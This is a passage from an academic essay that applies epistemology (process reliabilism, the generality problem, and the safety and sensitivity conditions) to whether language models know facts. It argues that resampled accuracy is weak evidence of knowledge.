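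The reliability of a process can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection from the philosopher Matthew Frise, who points out that believing the weather forecast is a more reliable process now than it was 20 years ago. A language model can become less reliable over time, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, its answers about who heads each government become less accurate every year after its training ends.

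### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman argue that problems like these are fatal to process reliabilism. In their main example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The particular chain of events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and this chain of events belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of vision, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). The *generality problem* is that these types differ greatly in reliability, so the theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

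An answer from a language model raises the same problem. Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, and it correctly says Punta Gorda every time. Suppose we also have its record on 1,000 questions. The figures below are invented, but they could all be true of one model.

| Description of the process | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answering any question | 620 of 1,000 | 62% |
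| Answering questions about capitals | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Answering questions about little-known places | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Answering questions about the capitals of little-known places | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Answering any question on which ten resamples agree | 380 of 400 | 95% |
| Answering this question | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The answer "Punta Gorda" fits the description in every row. If knowledge requires an accuracy of at least 70 percent, the model knows the capital of Toledo District under three of these descriptions and doesn't know it under the other three, even though the model and its answer are the same in all six. Anyone could add more rows, such as one for questions that the model answers the same way when they are reworded.

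Sampled accuracy corresponds to the last row, so researchers who use it have taken a position on the generality problem, usually without arguing for it.

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must choose the process type by a general principle rather than picking a convenient type for each case. Its verdicts must match defensible judgements about which beliefs are justified. And it must really be about reliability, so it can't sort beliefs into "based on good evidence" and "based on bad evidence" and then call the first group reliable. They compare talk of a "relevant type" to a theory that the "suitable type" of horse wins races, which is uninformative if we decide which horses are suitable by looking at which ones won.

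### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Goldman himself suggested in 1979 that the relevant processes should be *content-neutral*, meaning that they can take in beliefs about any subject. He wanted to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this process would never go wrong, but Goldman did not think that would make the resulting beliefs justified. The process is not content-neutral because it works only on inputs of the form "the Pope asserts this".

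The same rule would exclude the table's rows for capitals, little-known places and the single question about Toledo District, since each is defined by its subject. It would leave two rows. The first, answering any question, is too broad because it gives the model's belief about the capital of France the same 62 percent as its belief about an obscure medieval bishop.

The other surviving row, in which the resamples agree, is more promising. It also correctly counts the always-Paris model as unreliable, since that model's resamples agree on every country but are right only 5 percent of the time. But the row groups all the questions that a model answers consistently, whether it has learned the fact well or absorbed a popular mistake. A model that is 95 percent accurate across the whole group could still be consistently wrong on some subjects.

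Another idea is to use the types of process that ordinary people would name. In research by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues in the 1970s, 530 to 533 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Erik Olsson expects similar agreement about ways of forming beliefs, and that an experiment by Martin Jönsson supports this. People who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions tended to choose the same verbs for how the characters reached them. They also tended to judge a belief justified when they thought the process behind it was reliable.

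I doubt that this would transfer easily to language models, because

 people have no settled vocabulary for how a model reaches an answer. Some would say that it remembered, others that it predicted the next word. Everyday types are also too broad, as Conee and Feldman show with animals. Recognising a nearby giraffe and recognising a nearby crocodile are both cases of identifying a species by sight, but giraffes are obvious and crocodiles look like alligators. Questions about capitals vary in the same way, and a model's success with France is poor evidence about Toledo District.

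At the other extreme, we could define the type by every feature of the process that helped to cause the belief. This comes closest to sampled accuracy, which holds the weights, the prompt and the settings fixed. Conee and Feldman object with an example. Smith recognises an elm leaf because she knows what elm leaves look like. Jones counts the notches on the same leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he has decided for no reason is the magic number for elms. Only elms have that pattern of notches, so Jones's exact process is as reliable as Smith's, even though he has no idea what an elm looks like. Similarly, the always-Paris model is reliable when asked for the capital of France, but it gives the right answer without knowing it.

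The philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical rule that is meant to determine automatically how broadly to define the process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we start with the broadest information-processing procedure that the event belongs to. Within it, we choose the broadest group of cases that includes the event and can't be divided into parts with different accuracy.

Applied literally to a language model, Beebe's rule comes close to supporting sampled accuracy. It requires putting questions with different values of p into different groups, so the reliability behind each answer is its p. But the rule also separates France from the other 19 countries for the always-Paris model, and gives that model a reliability of 100 percent on France. The philosophers Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability collapse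 into truth. The collapse is easy to produce with software, because a program's random draws normally come from a starting number called a seed. Dividing the runs by seed as well would leave groups that are always right or always wrong.

### Choosing the type by its mechanism

The most natural remedy is to ask what produced the answer. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, defended a version of this for people. He held that each belief comes from one psychologically real function that turns features of experience into beliefs, and that the reliability of that function is what counts.

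This explains what is wrong with the always-Paris model. The same mechanism produces "Paris" for both France and Peru, so its record includes the wrong answer as well as the correct one. If a model has instead learned a separate fact about each country, its answer about France depends on what it learned about France.

Wallis makes a similar point about barns in *Internalism and Irrationality*. A lifelong city dweller can't generally tell barns from other farm buildings but is very good at recognising red barns. If the task is to identify buildings one at a time, Wallis says, the relevant process is the one that responds to red barns. That process is reliable, so when the city dweller identifies a red barn, they know it is a barn. If the task is to count all the barns in the area, their poor judgement about the other buildings matters too, and they don't know the total. Similarly, a model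 could know the capital of France while being very bad at listing the world's capitals, provided it uses a different process for France than for the countries it gets wrong.

Conee and Feldman doubt that mechanisms can settle which description of a process is the relevant one. A pot of water boiling at sea level is an instance of boiling water at sea level, of boiling water and of boiling a liquid, and all three descriptions are physically accurate. Likewise, the same computation in a language model might be an instance of retrieving the capital of France, of retrieving a capital and of retrieving a fact about a named place.

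The philosopher Jack Lyons has since proposed a more exact rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls perhaps the most fully developed of the psychological approaches. He defines the process type by the complete algorithm behind the belief and any variables that affect its performance in a lawlike way, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. For a language model, temperature would be an obvious candidate, and how often the fact appeared in training might be another. But enough variables would narrow the type back down to a single question.

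Even so, it seems best to look at mechanisms. They distinguish the always-Paris model from one that has learned the fact, which sampled accuracy can't do, and nobody has to choose the set of countries in advance. But identifying mechanisms takes other kinds of evidence. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside models for the difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. They also mention researchers who discard facts that a model can predict without using critical parts of the input. The always-Paris model would fail this test because it would still answer "Paris" with the country's name removed.

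Some philosophers would instead use the conversation to determine the type. Conee and Feldman accept that this sometimes works. If Jones lists three ways to start his old car and then says that the one he just used is reliable, everyone knows which type he means. A researcher who reports 90 percent accuracy on capitals is equally clear. But someone who simply says that a model knows the capital of France usually has no type in mind, or may have the wrong one. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, an observer thinks that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, but she actually recognised its song. Whether Smith knows depends on how she identified the bird, not on how the observer thinks she did.

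Goldman has more recently questioned whether the theory needs a unique type. In his example, Geraldine makes more than 80 percent of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry can tell that she has a reliable technique without being able to describe it in detail. This is a fair point about how people judge reliability, and it would let researchers call a model reliable before they understand its mechanism. But Henry has better evidence if he has watched Geraldine shoot from many places, because a player who could hit only one spot on the wall would also score every time if the hoop happened to be there.

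### Knowledge as an ability

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, take a different approach and grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They distinguish it from the "worldly" knowledge that people have, but suggest that models might have some of that too. On their account, a model's appropriate outputs are evidence that it has inferred the structure of a task, and that structure may reflect things and processes in the real world.

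The idea suits language models because we can apply it without first deciding whether they have ordinary human beliefs. It also gives a sensible result for the always-Paris model. That model hasn't picked up the structure of the task of naming capitals, because it gives the same answer for every country when different countries need different answers.

A definition in terms of abilities still needs someone to choose the task, much as reliabilism needs someone to choose the process. The always-Paris model, for example, has the ability to answer questions about the capital of France but not the ability to name capitals in general. The definition also needs a success rate, which depends on the task. People credit a basketball player with the ability to score from a distance if half the shots go in, but they expect far more from a pharmacist reading prescriptions.

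Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the proposal. One of their objections is that it treats language models as agents, when they are only models. If that is right, the abilities belong to the people who use the system, just as a map helps a walker find the way without knowing where anything is. The objection applies equally to reliabilism about language models, since being reliable doesn't make a map an agent. It has less force against someone who speaks only of quasi-beliefs, because a quasi-believer doesn't have to be an agent in any rich sense.

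### Reliable believers with no reason to trust themselves

Suppose someone solved the generality problem and a model's process, correctly described, turned out to be highly reliable. Some philosophers would still deny that the model knows anything, because it has no grounds for thinking that the process is reliable.

*Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel, 2012) examines the two best-known cases behind this objection. In Laurence BonJour's case, a woman called Amanda is a reliable clairvoyant. Beliefs about certain subjects come to her, and they are mostly or always true, but she has never checked any of them and nobody has told her how accurate they are. BonJour says that accepting such beliefs is irrational, because as far as Amanda can tell, they are no better than stray hunches. In Keith Lehrer's case, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature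 and causes accurate thoughts about it. Mr. Truetemp correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so and never looks at a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that he surely doesn't know the temperature.

A language model can be in much the same position. When researchers draw ten answers, they start afresh each time, so the model can't see its other nine answers, and it doesn't have the answer key either. If all ten answers are correct, the researchers have some reason to trust the next one. BonJour could say that this record supports the researchers' belief that Elizabeth died in 1603, but not the model's.

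BonJour and Lehrer are *internalists*, meaning they think knowledge requires something accessible from the believer's own point of view. Goldman, an *externalist*, denies this. He points out that people often forget how they learned something. He thinks their belief is still justified if the original evidence was good and memory preserved the belief, even if they can no longer defend it. Most people couldn't say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France. A model that learned this in training but can't name the source text seems no worse off in this respect.

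Goldman agrees, however, that Amanda and Truetemp don't seem to know. He thinks this is because people judge beliefs by comparing them with familiar examples of good and bad thinking. Clairvoyance and implanted thermometers match none of the good examples, so people rate them poorly even though they are reliable. Nagel replies that this would better explain having no clear reaction to the cases than having a negative one. Wallis suspects that the mention of clairvoyance biases readers, so he redescribes one of BonJour's cases with an unnamed "process P" instead. He thinks it is then contentious whether the believer knows. Language models are unfamiliar too, so a feeling that they can't know things may be weak evidence that they don't.

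Nagel's own reply is that, on a natural reading of the story, Truetemp is not reliable. The device puts thoughts in his head, but he still has to accept them, and he does so without checking them, even though they are puzzling and he doesn't know their source. That is a bad way to form beliefs even if every thought so far has been true. A process can produce a run of truths without being reliable, because reliability depends on what the process tends to do, including in situations that haven't come up.

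This is a useful warning about sampled accuracy, because a model that has given ten correct answers might have stated a wrong one just as readily if sampling had produced a different token. The comparison with Truetemp is exact only if a model has something like a separate stage at which it accepts an answer. If it doesn't, Nagel's diagnosis of Truetemp doesn't apply to the model, and neither does much of the intuition that Truetemp lacks knowledge.

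Another reply relies on a condition that Goldman added to reliabilism in 1979. Under it, a belief loses its justification if the believer has another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. A model that can resample its own answers would have such a process, since it could draw ten answers and decline to reply unless they all agreed. It would then withhold 1603 if it gave that answer only seven times in ten, but not if it gave it every time. This is a principled reason to prefer a strict threshold, but only for systems that can resample before they reply. The argument also depends on which process we consider, since taking the most common answer would still give 1603. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers have found counterexamples to Goldman's condition.

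*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) instead appeals to mechanisms that monitor a person's own thinking.

When a person's cognitive monitors work properly, they should make someone like Truetemp suspicious of thoughts with no apparent source, and that suspicion undermines his justification. Some language models have a rough counterpart. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would get a question right, and a model that answered confidently despite a low prediction would be open to the same criticism as Truetemp. If a model has no such monitor, an externalist can say that nothing undermines its reliable answers, while an internalist will object precisely to the lack of a monitor.

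A model can't fill this gap by checking its answers against what it already believes. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. When the gauge reads "full", she notes the reading and, relying on the gauge, also notes that the tank is full. After many such matches, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable. A model that checked its answers this way would likewise count them all as correct, so the always-Paris model would score 200 out of 200.

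## Safety and how easily the model could have been wrong

Safety concerns whether a believer could easily have been wrong on a particular occasion. A model with an excellent record on capitals can still get one of them right only through a lucky random draw, and a measure of reliability across many questions would miss this.

Bogardus (2012) quotes several versions of the safety condition in *Knowledge Under Threat*. Ernest Sosa wrote in 1999 that a belief is safe if "not easily would S believe that p without it being the case that p", where S is the believer and p is what they believe. Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Duncan Pritchard's 2005 version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. A world is nearby if it differs little from the actual one. If a person knows that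 p, their belief is true in all or nearly all of the nearby worlds in which they form it in the same way.

These versions allow different amounts of error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson and Sosa allow none in any close world, while Pritchard eventually allowed a little, but none in the very closest worlds. Williamson also holds that whether a case is similar enough to count depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. Even if he is right, a researcher with thousands of questions to label needs a way to pick out the similar cases before judging whether the model knows the answer.

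### The same belief or the same basis

Suppose a model answers 1603 only once in ten tries, gives other years the rest of the time, and has just answered 1603. Whether it could easily have been wrong depends on what we hold fixed.

*Belief safety* requires only that the model couldn't easily have held the same belief falsely. The belief that Elizabeth died in 1603 passes, because a different random draw wouldn't change the year of her death. Tries that produced other years don't count, since on those tries the model believed something else. Any correct answer about a settled fact would therefore pass, even one chosen by rolling dice.

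*Basis safety* covers any belief the model could easily have formed on the same basis. These include false beliefs in the other years, so the answer 1603 is unsafe. A wrong resample is evidence against knowledge only on this version of safety.

The same difference appears in mathematics, because mathematical truths could not have been false. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, imagines a man called Primo who thinks that a number is prime if its digits add up to a prime. Someone writes down 47 and asks whether it is prime. Since 4 + 7 = 11, Primo correctly says yes. His belief could not have been false, so it has belief safety. But the other person could easily have written 49. Primo would have called that prime too, since its digits add up to 13, although it is 7 × 7. His belief therefore lacks basis safety, which explains why he doesn't know that 47 is prime.

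In *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, Pritchard (2015) chooses basis safety for this reason, using the example of someone who forms mathematical beliefs by flipping a coin. If belief safety were enough, every correct answer a language model gave to a maths problem would be safe, however the model arrived at it.

Primo also shows how little resampling can reveal, since he could be asked about 47 a thousand times and answer correctly every time. The always-Paris model is just as consistent about France, and it fails basis safety only if a question about Peru counts as a nearby case with the same basis. Whether it does depends on how broadly the basis is described, which raises the generality problem again.

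### The nearby cases that resampling leaves out

Five things determine a model's answer on a particular occasion: the question q, its wording x, the context u (the rest of the prompt and settings such as temperature), the weights θ and the random draw r. Call each combination a case, c = (q, x, u, θ, r), and write A(c) for the answer in that case. Let N be the set of nearby cases that share the actual basis. The strict form of basis safety is then:

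A(c) is correct for every c in N

Pritchard's more tolerant version requires this in the closest cases in N and in most of the others. Belief safety is weaker than either version. It requires the model's actual answer to be correct in every case in N where the model gives that answer.

Resampling keeps q, x, u and θ as they were and changes only r. It therefore explores one part of N:

Nᵣ = {c in N : q, x, u and θ have their actual values}

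Sampled accuracy estimates p, which is the chance of a correct answer within Nᵣ.

A wrong resample is therefore much more informative than a correct one. The strict condition covers every nearby case, so one wrong answer from the same model to the same prompt violates it. The model that gives 1603 seven times in ten is clearly unsafe, although a reliabilist might accept it. Ten correct answers out of ten are still compatible with a p of about 0.74, and they don't test the other cases in N.

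The other cases in N are ordinary. A user could have worded the question differently about as easily as the random draw could have gone differently, and a model may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly. The user might also have said earlier in the conversation that Elizabeth died in 1601, or the operator might have told the model that it could decline to answer, an instruction that lowered accuracy in the tests by Yang, Chern and colleagues.

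### Training the same model again

The weights could also have been different. Before training, a program sets them to random numbers and usually shuffles the training text. Both steps depend on a random seed, so a different seed would have produced a different model from the same text.

To find out how much this matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Apart from two faulty runs at the largest size, overall accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same from run to run. Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

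κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two runs always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. It ended up at about 0.5. On a test where chance agreement is 25 percent, as it would be with four equally popular options, two runs would choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time and differ on more than a third of the questions, even though they would look equally reliable from their average scores.

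The disagreement is probably worst for obscure facts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed among five of the ten runs at each size. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the". But they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had at the beginning, when every run gave all tokens roughly the same probability. A question about Toledo District involves rare names, so its answer may depend more on the seed than an answer about France does.

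*Physics of Language Models* (2025) gives less reason to trust averages. The benchmark accuracy of its 1.3-billion-weight models varied greatly between seeds, even when the order of the text stayed the same and only the initial random numbers changed.

All these models are tiny by current standards. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger ones moved back towards agreement faster late in training, while the smallest never did, so two runs of a current model would probably agree more often. None of the three papers tests this on single facts in a large model, and doing so would be expensive.

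It is also debatable whether a repeat of training is a nearby case with the same basis. Pritchard points out that people can know things they discover by luck. A detective who finds a letter by chance still knows what it says. Perhaps a model that learned a date because of a lucky shuffle of its training data also knows that date.

But some luck in training seems worse than that. Suppose the training text gives 1603 and 1601 equally often, and the shuffle determines which year the model ends up giving every time. The model is then like a student who finds different dates in two textbooks, flips a coin and memorises the winner. If 1603 wins, the student will give that answer every time without knowing the date. Resampling would never expose this, but a few repeat training runs with different shuffles would. In practice, a model just trained on such text would more likely split its answers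 between the two years, but further training or a change of decoding can hide the split.

### Whether a 1 percent chance of error is close

A much better model might give 1603 with probability 0.99 and a wrong year with probability 0.01. The lottery problem gives philosophers a reason to hesitate before saying that this model could not easily have been wrong, although most people would say so.

Someone holds a losing ticket in a large, fair lottery. They believe it has lost, but only because a win was so unlikely. Most philosophers think this true belief isn't knowledge. If the ticket holder had read the result in a reliable newspaper, they would know the ticket had lost, even if a misprint were more likely than a win. So a high probability of being right isn't what separates knowledge from ignorance.

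Pritchard's explanation is that the possible world in which the ticket wins is very close to the actual one, because only a few coloured balls have to fall differently. He contrasts the lottery with a bet, at similar odds, that he will win the 100 metres at the next Olympics. Nobody would call losing that bet bad luck, because a great deal would have to change for him to win.

Sampling a token is almost literally a lottery, because the program draws a random number and a slightly different number can give a different year. On Pritchard's account, the case in which the model gives the wrong year is then about as close to the actual case as any error could be, and knowledge allows no errors in the closest cases. The model would fail to know the date even if the chance of a wrong year were one in a million. The sampling formula also gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero,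 so a model that samples at any temperature above zero would know nothing unless a cut-off such as top-p or a rounding error removed the wrong tokens.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, show that ordinary human knowledge faces a similar threat. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped marble has a minute chance of tunnelling through the floor. If every outcome with a non-zero chance were a close possibility, nobody could know that a marble they dropped would land on the floor. A defender of safety therefore has to say that some outcomes with a non-zero chance are not close possibilities.

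They argue that this reply doesn't go far enough. It is hard to deny that something with a *high* chance of happening could easily happen. Suppose so many people drop marbles at once that at least one marble will probably tunnel. Some close world then contains a tunnelling marble and a person who is wrong about where it will land. All these people are in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to say only some of them know. But if none of them knows, whether you know where your marble will land depends on how many strangers are dropping theirs.

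The argument also applies to benchmarks. If a model answers 1,000 questions with a 1 percent chance of error on each, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. With ten questions, it is just under 10 percent. It would be absurd if whether the model knew when Elizabeth died depended on how many other questions were on the test.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider three ways out, and each has a cost:

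- A defender of safety could tolerate error in a small share of close worlds. The model at 0.99 might then know the date. But so might the ticket holder know that the ticket has lost, and small risks add up: a model could know each of 69 facts at 0.99 and still have only an even chance of getting them all right.
- Safety could apply to one act of believing at a time, ignoring what other people believe and what else the same person believes. This removes the absurd dependence on the length of the test, but someone still has to decide whether a 1 percent chance of error on this one answer is close.
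- A defender could deny that even a high chance makes something close. Safety would then lose much of its connection with danger, which was what made it attractive.

Williamson (2009) holds in *Probability and Danger* that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure" and accepts that in extreme cases people know things that were objectively improbable. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he adds that some of these problems arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge.

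Others doubt that closeness explains the lottery case at all. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that closeness has no advantage over probability. Zhao and Baumann (2020), in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, argue that current versions of safety cannot easily rule out lottery beliefs without also ruling out everyday knowledge of things people haven't observed.

*Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination* (Ochoa, 2025) raises an objection using an Intergalactic Lottery. Each planet chooses one digit of the winning number by a vast process that takes nearly five thousand years, such as waiting for fungus to grow into the shape of a numeral. Annie has a ticket that differs from the winning number in every digit, so it could have won only if an astronomical number of these processes had gone differently. She believes on the odds alone that her ticket has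 lost. Her belief is true and very safe, yet she doesn't seem to know that the ticket has lost.

If Ochoa is right, the problem with lottery beliefs may be that they are based only on the odds. But the model outputs 1603 because of its training, and the 1 percent chance of a wrong answer enters only when the program draws a token. People who know a date sometimes say the wrong one by a slip of the tongue, and we don't conclude that they didn't know it.

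Whether a wrong draw is a slip or a false belief depends on what counts as belief in a model. If a model believes whatever it states, each wrong draw is a false belief in a very close case, and resampling is a partial test of safety. If its belief is a lasting state that underlies its answers, that state is the same on every draw, at least when the model answers without reasoning first. Resampling would then measure how firmly the model holds the belief, but not whether it could easily have formed a false one.

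### Stability that comes from the decoder

Greedy decoding shows the problem clearly because it removes all variation between draws without changing the model. The table compares three models that differ only in how strongly they favour 1603. The gap is the difference between the raw scores of 1603 and the next most probable year, assuming that a single token determines the year.

| Probability of 1603 | Probability of the next year | Gap in raw scores | Chance of ten out of ten at temperature 1 | Ten out of ten with greedy decoding |
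|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 82% | always |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 3% | always |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.002% | always |

With greedy decoding, all three models are perfectly stable. The model at 0.34 has no more information about Elizabeth than it had before, because the decoder uses only the scores and can't add information to them. The answers now carry less information, because nobody could tell from them which model produced them.

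Greedy decoding arguably changes the basis, since the model now relies on its top answer instead of a random pick. On that basis, it could not easily have said 1601 within Nᵣ, but safety also covers the rest of N. For the model at 0.34, any change in wording or context that moves the two scores by more than 0.03 relative to each other will flip the answer. For the model at 0.98, the shift would have to be about 150 times as large. In the Thinking Machines experiment, rounding errors alone changed some greedy answers.

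Ten identical answers at temperature zero are very weak evidence of safety. Probabilities at temperature 1 are more useful because they show how narrow the gap is between the top answer and the next most likely one. Researchers would still have to measure how much the scores change with the wording, the context or the training run.

### Knowledge in spite of danger

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. In *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge* (2004), Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone who pours a glass of water, drinks it and correctly judges that it is pure. A person standing nearby has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless toxin in the glass, and the drinker would still have judged the water pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh think that the drinker knows the water is pure, even though the belief could easily have been false.

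Bogardus also discusses a case from Juan Comesaña. Andy is holding a party and has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the road to the left. If Michael turns up, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house on the right. A guest almost comes disguised as Michael but changes his mind. Judy correctly tells him that the party is on the left. He seems to know where the party is, but if he had worn the disguise, the same directions would have been false.

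Bogardus replies that both arguments rest on a confusion between being in danger just before forming a belief and forming it unsafely. The danger is over once the woman has won and the guest has left his disguise at home. Bogardus still rejects the safety condition because of his own new counterexample, which is meant to avoid this mistake. Pritchard denies that the drinker knows. He thinks it is tempting to say otherwise because the drinker's success owes as much to their own abilities as it would in a normal case of knowledge.

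Dutant explains the intuitions by distinguishing what could easily have happened in the circumstances from what would happen in normal variations on them. Worlds with poisoned water or a relocated party are less normal than the actual one, so people disregard them. The same distinction applies to a new version of Primo's story, in which the numbers come from a list that could not easily have contained any on which his rule fails. He could not easily have been wrong, but he still doesn't know, because a normal list would include numbers on which the rule fails. A benchmark could similarly protect a model from error if it happened to include only questions on which a bad method works. Dutant leaves open whether these intuitions are correct, and suggests that it may be better to reject them than to change the account of safety.

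The toxin and relocated-party cases don't show that a model knows the answer when it gives 1603 seven times in ten. In both cases, the threat came from outside and had passed before anyone formed a belief. Similarly, if a company almost sent the question to a cheaper model, that would be no reason to doubt the better model's answer. But the random draw is part of how the model produces its answer, and a draw that gives 1601 is just as normal as one that gives 1603.

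## Sensitivity and whether the answer tracks the fact

An always-Paris model programmed to give that answer to every question would still answer "Paris" if Lyon were the capital of France. Its answer is correct, but it doesn't depend on which city is the capital. Sensitivity rules out counting true beliefs of this kind as knowledge.

The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge around this idea in 1981. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), a shortened reprint, S knows that p if:

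1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

Philosophers now call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 *adherence*. A belief that meets both *tracks* the truth.

Sensitivity gives the right result for Gettier's job applicants. If Smith had been carrying nine coins, he would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten, because he had counted Jones's coins.

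The first two conditions require a true belief in the actual situation. Adherence also requires the person to believe p in nearby situations where p is still true. Nozick uses an example from Gilbert Harman, in which newspapers report a dictator's death and then all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have believed the denials if he had heard them, so Nozick concludes that he doesn't know the dictator is dead.

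Fred Dretske had proposed a similar test in 1971, but he applied it to a person's reasons rather than to the belief. *Conclusive Reasons* (McBride 2017) explains that R is a conclusive reason for p if R would not be true unless p were true. A language model's training text is the closest thing it has to a reason for giving a date, so applying Dretske's test means considering whether that text would have been different if the date had been different.

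### Which method to hold fixed

In *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Barrington retells a case of the kind that forced Nozick to refine his conditions. A grandmother sees her grandson running around and believes he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Her belief therefore fails the sensitivity condition, but she clearly knows that he is well.

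Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. If her grandson were ill and she used the same method, looking at him, she would see that he was ill, so she meets the condition. Nozick qualified adherence in the same way.

Barrington objects that Nozick offers no principled way to decide how broadly to describe the method, which is the generality problem again. A very narrow description also makes sensitivity impossible. If the grandmother's method is "watching Grandson zip around", then she could use it on a sick grandson only if he were zipping around, and she would think he was well.

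"Running these weights on this prompt" is too narrow in the same way. The weights, prompt and settings determine the probability of every answer, and the year Elizabeth died is not a separate input. If she had died in 1604 but the weights were the same, the model would give 1603 as often as it does now. With the method defined this narrowly, no model could know a historical date from its training. Neither could a person who relied on memory, since someone with the same memories would still say 1603. The method therefore has to include how the model or the person acquired the information.

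### What resampling tests

Resampling changes only the random draw, while the weights and the world stay fixed. The ten answers can therefore show whether the model keeps giving the right answer across draws, which is one part of adherence, but not what it would have answered if Elizabeth had died in a year other than 1603.

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, makes the difference easy to see by restating the two conditions as probabilities. If b(p) means that S believes p, they become:

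adherence: P(b(p) | p) > t

sensitivity: P(not b(p) | not p) > s

The threshold t depends on how bad the person judging thinks it is to fail to believe a truth, and the threshold s depends on how bad they think it is to believe a falsehood.

If a model believes whatever it states, sampled accuracy estimates the adherence probability, but only for changes in the random draw. It does not estimate the sensitivity probability. On the question about France, the model hard-wired to always answer "Paris" has an adherence of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Raising τ from one correct answer in ten to ten in ten requires more adherence but no more sensitivity.

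Resampling also misses failures of adherence caused by changes to the weights. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They tested it on other facts that it had consistently answered correctly before this training. Its accuracy on those facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the facts it hadn't known. When the training included only known facts, accuracy ended at about 96 percent.

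None of the tested facts had changed. Kaplan and colleagues traced the loss mainly to interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Names that looked like random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Penalizing changes from the model's earlier output probabilities reduced the loss to about 2 points.

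Developers often train a model further, so the same model after another round of training is arguably a nearby case. A fact could pass a ten-of-ten rule today and fail it after that round, and no number of resamples from today's weights would reveal this.

### From the world to the text to the weights

If Elizabeth had died in 1604, court records and ambassadors' letters would have been different. Historians would have written 1604, and encyclopedias would have copied them. Training on that text would have produced different weights, and the model would probably have answered 1604. Sensitivity therefore depends on a whole chain:

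fact → text → weights → answer

The first link, between the fact and what people write about it, is strong for a well-documented date but may not be for a popular story. Suppose that TriviaQA's unproven claim about Thomas Edison's fear of the dark is true. A model that repeated the story would be right every time, but trivia writers would probably have told it even if it were false, just as people repeat popular misconceptions. Resampling can't distinguish such a true story from a well-documented date, since a model can repeat both equally consistently.

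A model can also learn a fact poorly from its training text, especially if few people write about it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training text of the OLMo model with how likely the model was to recall them. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of frequency was 0.93. This is strong evidence that recall depends on the training text, but frequent repetition would also help a model learn a myth.

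A model is in much the same position as someone who relies on testimony. *The resilience of sensitivity*, by Becker and Black, describes the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's proposal that the method behind a belief based on testimony should include both the speaker and how the speaker formed the belief. On that view, learning a date from careful historians and learning it from careless trivia writers are different methods, even if both write the same sentence.

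Training may not give much weight to this difference. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. The models learned these facts best when the documents agreed with one another and clearly reinforced the false claim. The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. If ordinary training works similarly, a model's sensitivity depends mainly on whether the people who wrote the text would have got the fact right. But ordinary text contains more disagreement than these documents did, and a model might learn from that disagreement which sources to trust.

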